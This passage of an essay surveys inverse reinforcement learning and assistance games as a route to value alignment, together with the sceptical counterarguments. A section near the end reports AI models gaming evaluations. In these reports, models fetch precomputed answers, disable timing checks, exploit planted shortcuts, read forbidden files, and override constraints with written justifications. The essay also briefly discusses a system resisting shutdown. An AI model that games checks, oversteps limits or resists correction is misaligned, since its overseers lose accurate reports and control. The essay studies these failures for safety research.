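The shared payoff makes both teaching and learning worthwhile, though neither appears in the formula. The robot earns more if it knows $\theta$, so the human gains by informing it, and the robot gains by watching closely or asking. The robot also doesn't adopt the human's wishes as its own. If it infers that she wants coffee, it tries to get her some but doesn't want any itself.

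Games in which players hold private information are usually very hard to solve. In CIRL the only private information is $\theta$, and Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that this reduces the game to a planning problem for a single decision-maker. The robot needs to track only the current state and the probability it assigns to each possible $\theta$.

Rohin Shah bases a second safety argument on the robot's uncertainty about the reward, in a post summarised in the Alignment Newsletter issue *Cooperative IRL as a definition of human-AI group rationality*. A system with one fixed estimate of the reward has a reason to block feedback that might change its goal, whereas one that spreads its belief over many rewards has reason to welcome it as evidence about what it is already trying to achieve. If a person reaches for the off switch, the uncertain system should conclude that it was doing something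 very bad and stop doing it, although it might still resist being switched off. The argument requires the true reward to be among the candidates, which will probably not be the case in practice, according to the newsletter.

### When expert behaviour is the wrong message

Hadfield-Menell and colleagues prove that the human's best move can differ from what an expert working alone would do, even when the robot expects expert behaviour. Their proof uses a game in which the human values each paperclip at $\theta$ and each staple at $1-\theta$, where $\theta$ is equally likely to be anywhere between 0 and 1. She first makes two items in any combination. The robot watches and then makes 90 paperclips, 90 staples, or 50 of each.

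An expert who ignores the robot makes two of whichever item she prefers, and one of each only if $\theta$ is exactly 0.5. If she makes two staples, a robot that expects this behavior infers that $\theta$ is below 0.5. Its average estimate of $\theta$ is then 0.25, so it makes 90 staples. If she makes one of each, the robot infers that she is indifferent and makes 50 of each.

Suppose $\theta$ is 0.49, so that she likes staples very slightly better.

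| Human makes | Reward from her items | Robot makes | Reward from its items | Total |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 staples | 1.02 | 90 staples | 45.90 | 46.92 |
| 1 paperclip, 1 staple | 1.00 | 50 of each | 50.00 | 51.00 |

She gives up 0.02 in reward on her own turn to gain 4.10 on the robot's. Making two staples would be the expert choice, but it would make her preference look much stronger than it is.

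The same calculation gives the range of $\theta$ in which the sacrifice is worthwhile. Choosing one of each leads to a total of 51 whatever $\theta$ is, and choosing two staples leads to $92(1-\theta)$. One of each is therefore at least as good as two staples when $\theta \ge 41/92$, or about 0.446. By symmetry, the upper limit is $51/92$, or about 0.554. The average $\theta$ in that range is still 0.5, so the robot has no reason to change how it interprets a choice of one of each, and the two policies are best responses to each other.

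The theorem shows that expert demonstrations can be the wrong choice, but not that they are usually much worse than the best one. Averaged over all values of $\theta$, the better policy in this game raises the total only from 69 to about 69.27. More generally, Hadfield-Menell and colleagues expect experienced users to adapt their demonstrations to the learner, so a system designed for expert demonstrations will be wrong about its most skilled users.

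They also tested the idea on a larger task, in which a simulated human steers a robot around a grid and the robot then has to act alone from a random starting point. The robot uses maximum-entropy IRL, a common method that looks for a reward under which the observed features are what one would expect on average. An expert demonstration heads for the best spot and stays there, so the robot learns little about the rest of the map. The instructive demonstration is the path $\tau$ that maximises

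$$\theta \cdot \phi(\tau) - \eta\,\lVert \phi_\theta - \phi(\tau) \rVert^2.$$

Here $\phi(\tau)$ is the sum of the features along the path, and $\phi_\theta$ is the sum the robot would expect from someone with reward $\theta$. $\eta$ sets how much reward the teacher will give up to make her path more instructive. On a map with two good areas, the instructive path visits both.

With 500 randomly drawn rewards, and with either 3 or 10 features, instructive demonstrations beat expert ones on all three measures, including the reward the robot lost by acting on its estimate. In a follow-up that varied how close to optimal the robot expected the human to be, the loss was smallest at an intermediate setting. A robot that expects random behaviour learns nothing from a demonstration, and one that expects perfect behaviour can't distinguish between the many rewards that predict the same path. The experiment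 shows how much instructive demonstrations can help, but it doesn't measure how often people would come up with them, because the simulated teacher knew the true reward and the robot's method exactly.

### Reading actions as messages

The best pair of policies in a CIRL game assumes that the human and the robot can agree on a code beforehand and follow it without error. Fisac, Gates and colleagues (2017), in *Pragmatic-Pedagogic Value Alignment*, replaced this with a model from research on how people teach each other. A pedagogic human chooses actions partly for what they will tell the robot, and a pragmatic robot interprets her actions with that in mind. She is still Boltzmann-rational, but the value of an action now depends on the robot's belief $b$:

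$$P(a^H \mid s, b, a^R; \theta) \propto \exp\big(\beta\, Q(s, b, a^H, a^R; \theta)\big).$$

The robot uses this probability to update its belief by Bayes' rule. The definition is circular because the robot's interpretation of an action depends on when people would choose it, which in turn depends on how the robot will interpret it. Fisac and colleagues solve for a fixed point, where the robot's interpretation and people's choices are consistent with each other.

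The test case is a simulated kitchen in which a robot helps a person cook without being told the recipe. In one run she wants soup, but the robot starts by expecting salad, which needs spinach. At her second turn she waits. A robot using standard IRL assumes she acts as if it already knew the recipe, and it fails to infer that she wants soup. A pragmatic robot reasons that someone who wanted salad would have added the spinach, so she must want soup. She takes the same actions in both cases, but only the pragmatic robot helps her finish the meal.

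With four possible recipes, the pairs cooked the right one this often:

| Human and robot | $\beta = 1$ | $\beta = 2.5$ | $\beta = 5$ | Perfectly rational human |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Expert human, standard IRL | 24% | 38% | 46% | 71% |
| Pedagogic human, pragmatic robot | 29% | 70% | 97% | 100% |

The last column matters most for the communication argument, because even a human who never makes a mistake fails to convey her recipe 29% of the time if she acts as an expert and the robot takes her actions at face value. At $\beta = 1$ neither pair does much better than picking one of the four recipes at random, so good teaching isn't enough when the human is very erratic. The humans in this test were simulated and followed the robot's model of them exactly.

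There can be more than one fixed point. If a person can press a red or a blue button to request a red or a blue object, a code in which each button requests the object of the other color works as well as the obvious one, provided the person and the robot both use it. Fisac and colleagues expect people to settle on the more natural code, but their method doesn't guarantee that a robot will settle on the same one.

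Lazarski and Fisac (2026), in *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, connect this kind of reading to whether people can correct a robot. In their example a human and a robot take turns adding blocks to a tower of two. One shape needs both remaining blocks at the side, and the other needs one at the side and one on top. Suppose she wants the first shape, and the robot gives it a prior probability $b$. She puts a block at the side. That is the only sensible move for the first shape but one of two for the second, so a robot using standard IRL raises its probability only to

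$$\frac{2b}{1+b}.$$

At $b = 0.2$ this comes to one third, so the robot puts its own block on top and builds the wrong shape. If she puts her block on top instead, the robot becomes certain that she wants the second shape. Whenever $b$ is below one third, nothing she can do will get her the shape she wants, however rational the robot takes her to be.

A pragmatic robot avoids the trap. It reasons that someone who wanted the second shape could have removed all doubt by putting her block on top, so a block at the side must mean the first shape. Its probability for the first shape goes to 1 in a single step from any starting belief. The proof covers perfectly rational players and tasks in which every goal has its own signal and signalling carries no penalty. Lazarski and Fisac argue that interpreting people this way gives them more control even when the robot's model of them is inaccurate. But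 someone who wants the second shape and puts her block at the side without thinking about the robot will get the first shape.

### A learner that expects a good lesson

Brown and Niekum built the same expectation into a learner that watches demonstrations and doesn't act alongside the teacher. Standard Bayesian IRL scores a candidate reward by how well it explains each demonstrated action separately. Their method, Bayesian Information-Optimal IRL (BIO-IRL), also asks whether the whole set of demonstrations would have been a good lesson for that reward:

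$$P(D \mid R) \propto \exp\big(-\lambda \cdot \text{infoGap}(D, R)\big) \cdot \prod_{(s,a) \in D} P\big((s,a) \mid R\big).$$

The product is the standard score, which assumes Boltzmann-rational choices. To find the information gap, the learner assumes the candidate $R$ is true and uses the set-cover algorithm to compute the best lesson for it, cut to the number of demonstrations the learner received. It then uses the angles between half-space constraints to measure how closely those from the computed lesson, and those from the demonstrations it received, match the full set for $R$. The gap is the difference between these two measurements. $\lambda$ represents the learner's confidence that its teacher chose well, and at $\lambda = 0$ the method becomes ordinary Bayesian IRL.

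This lets the learner draw conclusions from what the teacher left out. Suppose the teacher shows a single route in the six-cell grid, starting from the bottom right. If the grey cell were bad enough to justify a detour, a good teacher would have started from the top right, because that one route conveys everything. So the learner favors rewards that make the shortcut through the grey cell acceptable. This inference is unfounded if the teacher had no particular reason for starting from the bottom right.

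Brown and Niekum tested BIO-IRL on a simulated table with a bin at each corner. The learner has to work out which bins the demonstrator prefers, given how far the ball is from each. The researchers drew 50 random rewards, generated a lesson for each with their teaching algorithm, and showed the demonstrations one at a time. BIO-IRL learned from fewer demonstrations than standard Bayesian IRL. The test favoured BIO-IRL, because the learner judged the lessons with the same algorithm that generated them.

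BIO-IRL is relevant to safety because it produces a narrower posterior, the learner's distribution of belief over rewards after it has seen the demonstrations. A robot can use this distribution to calculate how much a plan would lose under each reward that is still possible. A common summary is the 95th percentile of that loss, which the loss has at most a 5% chance of exceeding.

Suppose the robot in the mug example plans to carry a full mug straight across the rug, in the house where going round takes ten squares. If the spill weight is −2, crossing is the best plan and loses nothing. If it is −9, crossing totals −10 and going round totals −6.86, so the plan loses 3.14. A robot that gives −9 a 10% chance has a 95th-percentile loss of 3.14 and ought to check with its owner first. If a better lesson cuts that chance to 3%, the 95th-percentile loss drops to zero and the robot can go ahead.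 A narrower posterior thus supports a tighter bound on the loss, but only if the learner had good grounds for ruling out the other rewards. If the true weight is −9 and the robot misread the lesson, the tighter bound is false.

### Rewards that people can read and edit

People can also examine an explicit reward. In *Interactionless Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, Malomgré and Simoens (2026) argue that current methods mix safety training into the parameters that hold a system's skills, so developers can't transfer the result to a new model or correct it without retraining. They call this problem "Alignment Waste" and propose learning a separate reward from expert data and keeping it as a component that people can inspect, edit and reuse.

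They describe a maintenance cycle for such a reward. People first set formal constraints and filter the expert data against them. Automated agents then search for situations where the learned reward is wrong and group similar flaws so that a human expert can judge many at once. After each repair, further tests check for new faults and for any loss of previously good behaviour. The expert gives final approval, and the cycle starts again.

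With a small linear reward, the mug owner could read the spill weight and correct it before lending the robot to a neighbour with a bigger rug.

Malomgré and Simoens acknowledge that simple models, such as those that compare a new case with stored examples, are easy to edit but generalise poorly, while deep networks generalise well but can lose other knowledge when edited. Their proposed reward measures how closely a situation resembles the expert data, so it may give a low score to a safe situation that no expert visited, and it will give a high score to a habit that all the experts share, even if nobody values it. They present the scheme as a research agenda and report no experiments that test it as a whole.

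*Inverse RL Helps Align AI by Imitating Humans* (2026) describes a more modest method for language models. A developer picks a small set of features, and a simple classifier learns to tell expert writing from the model's own output using only those features. The classifier's score is used as the reward, both during training and when the finished model is in use. This reward is small enough for people to inspect, but it doesn't account for any feature the developer left out.

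### Measuring how much supervision a task needs

Brown and Niekum also propose using their teaching algorithm to measure how hard a task is to teach, defined as the number of demonstrations in its shortest complete lesson, and to rank standard test problems by this difficulty. The measure could help with safety by showing developers when a task needs more supervision than they have provided. On 6×6 grids, the algorithm chose more demonstrations as the number of features rose, which fits the idea that people need to give more information when more features matter.

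Brown and Niekum describe the measure as a lower bound on the number of questions a learner would have to ask, but a greedy lesson can be longer than the shortest one. By the covering argument in the previous section, 17 demonstrations that supply 40 constraints show only that every complete lesson needs at least five demonstrations. Developers could also use the measure only on test problems where they wrote the reward themselves, so they would have to hope that real tasks with similar features are about as hard.

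### Larger games and fewer examples

For years the main objection to assistance games was that nobody could solve one of realistic size. *An Efficient, Generalized Bellman Update For Cooperative Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2018) exponentially reduced the computation needed for exact solutions, but games with more than about twenty possible goals were still too large to solve. In *AssistanceZero*, Laidlaw, Bronstein and colleagues (2025) solved a game with more than $10^{400}$ possible goals.

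The assistant helps a player build a house in a version of Minecraft, on a grid of 11 × 10 × 10 blocks. Only the player can see the plan of the house. Each correct placement or removal of a block earns them both a point, and each wrong one loses them a point.

A standard reinforcement-learning algorithm failed at this. Early in training, most of the assistant's blocks were wrong, so it learned to build almost nothing. Laidlaw and colleagues tried rewarding it only for its own blocks, which helped slightly. They warn that this could be dangerous because the assistant might benefit from keeping the player from building. The method that worked, AssistanceZero, separates guessing the goal from acting on the guess. A neural network predicts which block belongs in each position and what the player will do next, and a search procedure uses these predictions to plan.

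Laidlaw and colleagues compared it with an assistant that first learned to predict players' moves and then to imitate a human helper, much as developers begin training a chatbot. The table shows averages with a simulated player on houses outside the training set.

| Assistant | House completed | Player's building actions | Share built by the assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 90.0% | 245 | – |
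| Imitation of a human helper | 90.4% | 241 | 2.9% |
| AssistanceZero | 92.6% | 179 | 26.0% |

They then ran a study in which 16 people each built the same house alone and with three different helpers, in varying order. On a five-point scale of helpfulness, participants rated the imitating assistant 1.7, AssistanceZero 3.1 and an expert human 4.0. They also needed significantly fewer actions with AssistanceZero than alone. Participants were most impressed that, after they broke one or two blocks it had placed wrongly, AssistanceZero removed others that were wrong for the same reason.

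This is good evidence that a machine can act usefully while unsure of its goal and learn from one or two corrections. It is weaker evidence about teaching, because the simulated players that the assistant trained with imitated how people build and were not designed to inform it. The imitating assistant was also a weak baseline, since its examples of human help came from only nine recorded games, and Laidlaw and colleagues didn't compare AssistanceZero with full training on human feedback. Assistants trained with players that only maximised reward did worst across the range of simulated players, while the best ones trained with players that combined planning with imitation of real people.

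Laidlaw and colleagues also sketch how to train a language model this way. Messages would be the actions, a written description of a task would be the hidden goal, and a second model would judge whether the conversation achieved it. An assistant that fooled the simulated user would still score badly, as long as the judge is harder to fool than the user. This would remove one incentive for deception that exists when models are trained on human approval.

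Other researchers have begun to adapt assistance games to language. *Flexible Agent Alignment with Goal Inference from Open-Ended Dialog* (2025) describes an agent that keeps an explicit list of hypotheses about what the user wants and revises it as the conversation goes on. In three kinds of task, the agent acted on the user's preferences better than agents that relied on the conversation alone. It also left a readable record of the goals it inferred.

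Verbal instructions can also help a learner get more information from a few demonstrations. *Masked IRL* (2025) uses a language model to work out from an instruction which parts of the situation matter, so that the learner can ignore the rest. If the mug owner says "keep drinks off the rug" while she walks round it, the learner is less likely to infer that she was avoiding the lamp.

An assistant that can talk also has to decide when a question is worth the interruption. *Rational Clarification by Assistive Agents via Value-of-Information Reasoning* (2026) treats this decision as part of the game, and its agent considers how much an answer would improve its help. In the office-supplies game, a robot that has seen nothing makes 50 of each item and gets an average reward of 50, while one that knows $\theta$ gets about 67.8. A question that reveals $\theta$ is therefore worth asking if interrupting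 the human reduces the reward by less than about 17.8. The question is worth much less if she would answer only "about equal" or "not equal", because the robot still wouldn't know which item she prefers.

Most of these methods fix a model of the human in advance and train the assistant to respond to it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (2026) instead lets both sides adapt over repeated rounds, and gives efficient algorithms that each can use to improve its own policy without a central planner. The guarantee compares their total reward with a fixed fraction of what the best joint policy would have obtained. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues pointed out in 2016 that nobody can program the human half of the team, and left that difficulty open. The new paper addresses it, but the guarantee holds only if the human follows her half of the algorithm.

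## The case that it leaves the hard part of alignment unsolved

Good teaching can transfer a reward function from someone who has it to a machine that lacks it, but sceptics think this was never the hard part of alignment. Nobody has a reward function for human values to teach. A machine can't infer one from behaviour without a theory of human error, and a machine that has worked out what people want may still pursue something else. Developers also use other methods to give leading AI models their objectives.

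### A teacher who already has the answer

Brown and Niekum's set-cover algorithm needs the true reward weights and the policy that is optimal under them. Nobody can write down the weights for human values, and anyone who could would still have to work out the optimal policy, including the best way to run a hospital or design a city. A developer who had both would have no alignment problem left to solve, because she could run the policy.

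Brown and Niekum acknowledge part of this objection, noting that a learner can't use the algorithm directly to choose its own questions because the algorithm requires the optimal policy in advance. The objection doesn't apply to BIO-IRL, their learner that expects to be taught well, because it can generate its own candidate rewards and run the algorithm on each one.

The best reply is that people can often act on a preference they can't write down. Zhu and colleagues give the example of someone who wants to automatically extract information from web documents. She knows what she is looking for and can pick out representative examples, but she can't write the model that would find it. They also point out that a teacher can measure how well the lesson worked by testing the learner, without knowing any target parameters. The mug owner could watch the robot carry drinks through a few rooms and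 see whether she likes the result.

The learner can also help her choose. When the task is to teach a cut-off between 0 and 1, the learner can describe which examples would be most useful without knowing the cut-off. Zhu and colleagues suggest that it could ask the teacher for one example just below the cut-off and one just above, such as 0.29 and 0.31 for a cut-off of 0.3. A household robot could similarly ask its owner for the longest detour she would still make with a full mug. With the time weight at −1, a detour of three squares shows only that the spill weight is below −1.71. If she accepts a detour of ten squares, the weight must be below −5.51, a much tighter constraint that she can supply without thinking about weights.

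The robot also doesn't need a complete account of her values. To carry drinks, it needs to know how bad a spill is compared with a delay, but not her views on education or justice. The reply therefore largely succeeds for narrow tasks, but it gives up the guarantee that the lesson is complete. Set-cover teaching could provide that guarantee because the algorithm compared the lesson with a full list of constraints. A person who chooses examples by judgement has no such list, so she can't tell whether she has left out a constraint.

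### Telling values from mistakes

Paul Christiano, an alignment researcher, argues that the main difficulty would remain even if the learner had far more than any teacher could give it. In what he calls the "easy goal inference problem", the learner has unlimited computing power and a complete lookup table of what a person would do after any sequence of observations. It must find any reasonable representation of any reasonable approximation to what that person wants. Christiano considers this problem wide open.

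The table lists what the person would do if someone asked her to teach, so it already contains every lesson she could give. Choosing demonstrations well reduces the amount of data a learner needs, but that doesn't help here because the learner already has all the data. The table also contains her answers to every question about her values, but the learner would still have to decide which answers to believe.

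Suppose the table shows that the mug owner often leaves half-full mugs on the arm of the sofa. She may like having them within reach, or she may forget them. Both explanations predict the same entries. A robot that accepts the first should leave the mugs alone, and one that accepts the second should take them to the kitchen.

Christiano calls the model of human mistakes "the main affair". With a perfectly accurate model of a person's behaviour, a machine can imitate her but not improve on her decisions. To do better, it needs to know which parts of her behaviour to discard. Ordinary machine learning can't supply this because it evaluates models by their predictive accuracy, which doesn't separate good decisions from bad ones. Christiano also doubts that a principled answer exists. Asking what the human brain is optimising would most likely lead to something like reproductive success, which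 isn't what people mean by their values.

He makes an exception for narrow domains, where people behave roughly rationally and a simple error model is roughly right. He thinks the approach can work for driving from one place to another but probably not for designing a city, running a company or setting good policies. This supports the reply about carrying drinks, but only for narrow domains.

### Why simplicity cannot choose

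Mindermann and Armstrong (2018), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, show why a natural response to Christiano fails. That response is to let the learner infer a person's values and her mistakes together and prefer the simplest explanation that fits. They describe a person by a reward function $R$ and a planner $p$, which is a rule that turns any reward function into a policy and contains all of her rationality, biases and blunders. A pair $(p, R)$ is compatible with her behaviour $\pi$ if $p(R) = \pi$.

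Every reward function belongs to some compatible pair, because a planner can output $\pi$ whatever the reward is. Behaviour alone therefore can't rule out any reward function. Three simple pairs show how much the compatible explanations can differ.

| Planner | Reward | What a robot would do if it maximised that reward |
|---|---|---|
| Fully rational: takes the action with the highest immediate reward | 1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Copy her |
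| Fully anti-rational: takes the action with the lowest immediate reward | −1 for whatever she does, 0 for anything else | Anything except what she would do |
| Indifferent: behaves the same way whatever the reward | 0 everywhere | Anything at all |

All three predict the mug owner's behaviour perfectly, in every room and with every mug. Amin and Singh's remedy for ambiguity is to watch the same agent in several well-chosen environments. That doesn't help here because it assumes that the agent acts optimally, which is now in question.

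Mindermann and Armstrong measure simplicity by Kolmogorov complexity $K$, the length of the shortest computer program that produces a given object. Take any compatible pair $(p, R)$, including the one that describes her correctly. A short program can run the planner on the reward and obtain $\pi$, and another short program can turn $\pi$ into the indifferent planner $p_\pi$ with a reward of zero. So

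$$K(p_\pi, 0) \le K(p, R) + c,$$

where $c$ is the small cost of those extra steps. The same argument covers the rational and anti-rational pairs. No explanation of her behaviour, however sensible, can be much simpler than these three.

A sensible explanation is probably much longer, because it has to specify how large each bias is and when it appears. In one experiment that Mindermann and Armstrong cite, the last digits of people's social security numbers changed how much they would pay for goods, and the effect seemed stronger for chocolate than for wine. A correct planner would have to reproduce such details and classify them as errors. Suppose her behaviour takes 1,000 bits to describe, the indifferent pair takes 1,020 and the sensible pair takes 1,500. A prior that halves with each extra bit favours the indifferent pair by a factor of $2^{480}$.

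Even if a learner could exclude those three pairs, it would still have to rule out another. If $(p, R)$ is compatible with a person's behavior, so is the pair that reverses both the planner and the reward, because the two reversals cancel out. Reversing both adds only a few bits to the description, and nothing guarantees that the true pair is the shorter of the two.

The teaching algorithm's half-space constraints depend on the assumption that the demonstrator makes no mistakes. If the learner instead assumed that she always chose the worst action, every inequality would reverse. From the same two mug trips, it would infer $w_{\text{time}} \ge 0$ and $w_{\text{spill}} \ge 1.71\, w_{\text{time}}$. Weights of (1, 9) satisfy both, so the robot could conclude that she enjoys delays and enjoys carrying full mugs over the rug even more. A complete lesson narrows the possible rewards to a small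 cone, but the learner's assumption about her rationality determines which way the cone points.

The harm could be large. Mindermann and Armstrong use an earlier theorem, which implies that for any policy the robot follows, some reward function makes its loss at least half the maximum possible.

The inequality and the reversal argument have been proved for any programming language that can express the basic operations briefly. The condition is needed because one could design a perverse language in which the correct pair has the shortest description. But the claim that a sensible pair is much longer is a conjecture, because nobody can define "sensible" precisely, and anyone who could would have nearly solved the problem. Mindermann and Armstrong support the conjecture with evidence that judgements of rationality vary between cultures, between people, and even with the order of the questions.

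People constantly judge one another's wishes and mistakes, and often agree. The theorem applies to people as much as to machines, so people must share some assumptions that they didn't get from observation. Mindermann and Armstrong call these normative assumptions, meaning beliefs about which rewards are likely and what counts as roughly rational. They propose looking for the smallest set that would let a machine infer the rest from data. This set would assume more than a preference for simple explanations, which is too weak, but less than the view that people choose the best action apart from random errors, which is too strong. They also warn that a learner with a misspecified model can make disastrous decisions with high confidence.

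A deliberate lesson can supply one modest assumption of this kind. When the mug owner tells the robot to learn from these two trips, she vouches for them, which she doesn't do for the mugs on the sofa. The robot has to take her word for it, but that is a reasonable assumption to build in for a narrow task. However, she can vouch only for behaviour that she can recognise as good, and Christiano is concerned with decisions that no available expert can make well.

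### Knowing what people want without pursuing it

Even a machine with the right reward function in its memory might not act on it. This argument began with a different worry, about badly stated wishes. In Eliezer Yudkowsky's *The Hidden Complexity of Wishes*, a device called the Outcome Pump brings about whatever outcome its user specifies. The user's mother is inside a burning building, so he asks for her to be far from its centre. Hurling her out of the building would satisfy the request. An emergency button for registering regret doesn't protect him, because a falling beam that kills him before he can press it also satisfies the specification.

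Taken by itself, the story supports value learning, since a device with a fuller account of the user's wishes would do better. Writers at the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), which Yudkowsky co-founded, later added an objection to value learning. They argued that an advanced AI would understand what the user meant, but its goal would come from its original design, which programmers have to settle before the system can understand them. Learning later what they intended would give it no reason to change that goal. Similarly, people know that natural selection favored sex because it leads to reproduction, but they use contraceptives anyway.

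OpenAI's GPT-4, released in 2023, gave sensible answers to ethical questions and usually did what users meant. Some critics concluded that MIRI had overestimated the difficulty of one part of alignment, obtaining an explicit function that tells good outcomes from bad, since developers could now ask the model. They granted that getting a system to pursue good outcomes was a separate problem.

Yudkowsky answered that he had always expected an advanced AI to predict human judgements. He thinks the complexity of human wishes matters because a complicated target is harder to put into a system's preferences. Critics replied that the target can now be described briefly as "whatever GPT-4 calls good". One objection was that "phone a stranger and ask what is good" is just as short, and nobody thinks it solves alignment. Part of the disagreement was over the meaning of "human values". Some participants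 meant the answers people give today, and others meant what people would endorse after long and careful reflection.

Joe Carlsmith, in *How human-like do safe AI motivations need to be*, points out that current systems train first on a vast amount of human writing, so they have to grasp concepts such as honesty and harmlessness very early. This weakens the part of MIRI's argument in which programmers must fix the goal before the system understands such concepts. Carlsmith accepts that a system can understand these concepts without being motivated by them.

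The core of the objection therefore still holds, and the dispute has weakened the case for teaching in one respect. Language models have made it easier to find out what people want, which is the part of alignment that teaching addresses, but they have done much less to solve the hard part.

Defenders of teaching have a good answer for systems like the household robot. Developers write the robot's planning program themselves and give it the inferred reward to maximise, so the robot pursues whatever reward it infers. The gap appears when developers instead train a large network with rewards and hope that it comes to pursue what the rewards stood for, which is how they train the leading models.

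### Models that state the intent and act against it

Recent tests show the gap in practice. *Recent Frontier Models Are Reward Hacking* (2025), by the AI-evaluation non-profit METR, describes a task in which OpenAI's model o3 had to write a fast program for graphics chips. Instead, o3's program looked up the correct answer, which the scoring software had already calculated, and disabled a step that the timer needed to measure its speed. When METR asked whether this plan followed the user's intention, o3 answered "no" ten times out of ten. On another task, it cheated in 14 of 20 attempts even though the instructions presented the work as helping scientists and having real consequences. On some other tasks, though, o3 consistently judged that its shortcuts were what the user wanted.

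*BAITBENCH* (Prasad, Anto and colleagues, 2026) planted optional shortcuts in machine-learning tasks. In one task, the data came from many sources, such as users or devices, each with its own hidden offset. The same sources appeared in the training data and the public test, so an agent could look up a source's average instead of predicting from the features. This raised the public score but failed on a hidden test with new sources. Across seven agents and three kinds of task, 57.1% of judgements classed the final solution as cheating.

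An instruction that warned against such shortcuts lowered the rate only from 60.2% to 54.0%. GPT-5.4's rate fell by 24 points, but DeepSeek V4 Pro cheated more often. Another AI judge then reviewed the runs that both earlier judges had classed as cheating. For six of the seven agents, it found signs that the agent was aware of the shortcut in 88.4% to 100% of those runs. This doesn't show that the agents recognized the shortcuts as wrong. DeepSeek's model usually described its shortcut as a successful strategy.

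Britain's AI Security Institute (AISI) reports a similar mixture in the cybersecurity tests in *Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations*. Every model tried to cheat some of the time. Some considered in their written reasoning whether an action would be cheating and then went ahead. But when AISI asked the models afterwards, they called their behaviour wrong less than half the time, possibly because some had misunderstood the rules. Misunderstanding the rules is a failure of inference, which better teaching could help correct.

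Other cases are harder to explain as confusion. MIRI's *The State of Reward Hacking in AI* (2026) notes that agents sometimes ignore instructions not to cheat even while referring to those instructions in their reasoning. *CheatBench* (2026), a test from the Center for AI Safety, includes opportunities to cheat in tasks from mathematics to office work. *Випробування показали найбільш оманливий ШІ*, a report from the Ukrainian news site 24tv.ua, describes a run in which one of Anthropic's Claude Opus models failed seven times to design a protein and then found a file with another agent's results. The model wrote that it should not look at or copy the file, and then read it. Nobody had expressly forbidden this, so the model had correctly inferred the rule it broke.

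*Why Agents Compromise Safety Under Pressure* (2026) distinguishes such behaviour from the older kind of reward hacking, in which a system finds a loophole by accident, without knowing that people would object. Under pressure, advanced models recognise a hard constraint, override it to finish the user's task, and write a justification. In these cases the models serve one of the user's wishes but give it more weight than the user would.

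Two findings limit how much one can conclude. METR's *June 2026 progress report* describes deceptive or overreaching actions as routine on hard tasks, but METR knows of no egregious attempts to gain long-term power outside artificial scenarios. The newest models also cheat much less in some tests. TechRadar's *A model that cheats on low-stakes tasks points to larger problems* covers results from the security company Gray Swan, in which OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs across 25 scenarios and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%, while several other companies' models exceeded 10%.

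Gray Swan traces the cheating to training that rewards a model for passing a check, since the model can learn to pass it without doing the task. The best reply for defenders of reward learning is therefore that the models learned to cheat from faulty rewards, and a reward closer to what people meant might have prevented it. METR doubts that this would be enough, because where no automatic score exists, a model can still learn to convince its judge instead of doing what the user intended. METR also warns that punishing detected cheating may teach models to cheat in ways people don't detect, so a low measured rate of cheating needs careful checking.

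### How developers give models their objectives

Learning a goal from a few examples is useful for almost any product. Brown and Niekum introduce their work with the hope that everyday users could program robots to do household chores, and companies have good reason to pay for that. Christiano expects ordinary progress in AI to produce systems that predict human behaviour and imitate experts well. He therefore asks what people need to know to control AI beyond what they need to build it. A method that needs fewer demonstrations mostly helps people build AI.

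Yet Christiano also sees an advantage in the commercial appeal. Researchers can build working systems now, find out which difficulties are real, and make control a normal part of AI development. In each domain where AI can act effectively, they can check whether it can also do so on goals it inferred from users. If it can't, control has fallen behind capability. This is a fair defence of research on goal inference, but it gives no particular reason to want shorter lessons.

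The objection is also practical, because leading language models don't get their objectives from inverse reinforcement learning on optimal demonstrations. Developers usually train a model on human text and then combine several other methods.

| Method | What people supply | What the model learns from |
|---|---|---|
| Imitation | Examples of good answers | The examples themselves, with no inferred reward |
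| Comparisons | Judgements about which of two answers is better | A reward model fitted to those judgements |
| Graded tasks | A task and a way to check the result | The score |
| Written principles | A document that describes good behaviour | An AI model's judgement of how well an answer follows it |

Comparisons come closest to the subject of teaching. Larian and colleagues showed that an error-free comparison yields the same kind of inequality as a demonstration, so developers could in principle use a theory of good lessons to choose which pairs of answers to show people. But the mathematics assumes a short list of features with one weight each, whereas a chatbot's reward model is itself a large network. *Reward Hacking in Language Model Agents* (2026) describes how the trained model often exploits flaws in the reward model, earning high scores with incoherent or undesirable answers. In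 the paper's own experiments with agents, training directly on a visible reward reliably raised that reward but did not improve a hidden measure of safety, and sometimes made that measure worse.

When models train on graded tasks, there is usually no human demonstration to interpret, because the developer writes the grading check. METR thought in 2025 that its tests probably resembled this kind of training more than training on human preferences or written principles, which may be why models cheated on them. In NDTV's 2026 article *Leading AI Models Cheat But Don't See It As Wrongdoing*, Jeffrey Ladish of the non-profit Palisade Research says that developers reward models for "what looks good to us" and have no direct way to make them care about what people care about. Teaching a reward function more quickly would not give developers a way to do this.

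People are also becoming less involved as teachers. *Toward a Theory of Value in AI Alignment*, a review of 94 research papers, describes a move away from human annotators toward synthetic data and AI judges. It also found that most of the papers never define values and use preferences as a stand-in, which can reduce complex ideas to a choice between two options. Human examples arguably matter more when there are fewer of them. A small, well-chosen set might be what an AI judge needs, but if it learned the wrong lesson from them, it would repeat the mistake every time it graded an answer.

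## What random mistakes do to a short lesson

Even the sceptics accept that a person can teach a reward for a narrow task such as carrying drinks, but people make mistakes in narrow tasks too. One wrong action in a set-cover lesson can permanently rule out the true reward, and because the lesson has no redundant examples, it may contain nothing that exposes the mistake. Learners that expect some errors cope better, but they need either more examples or someone who can say how good each demonstrator is.

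### Where the proof needs a perfect teacher

Brown and Niekum prove their guarantee for learners that treat every demonstrated action as at least as good as every alternative. Bayesian IRL doesn't obviously do this, because its Boltzmann-rational model allows for mistakes. Brown and Niekum therefore let the noise parameter $\beta$ go to infinity. If some demonstrated action has a lower Q-value than an alternative under a candidate reward $R$, the probability of that action goes to zero, and so does the likelihood of the whole lesson $D$:

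$$\lim_{\beta \to \infty} P(D \mid R) = 0.$$

The limit removes only false rewards if the teacher is perfect, but a single action that is suboptimal under her own reward gives the true reward a likelihood of zero. Because the likelihood is the product of the probabilities of all the demonstrated actions, it stays at zero no matter how many correct actions she demonstrates.

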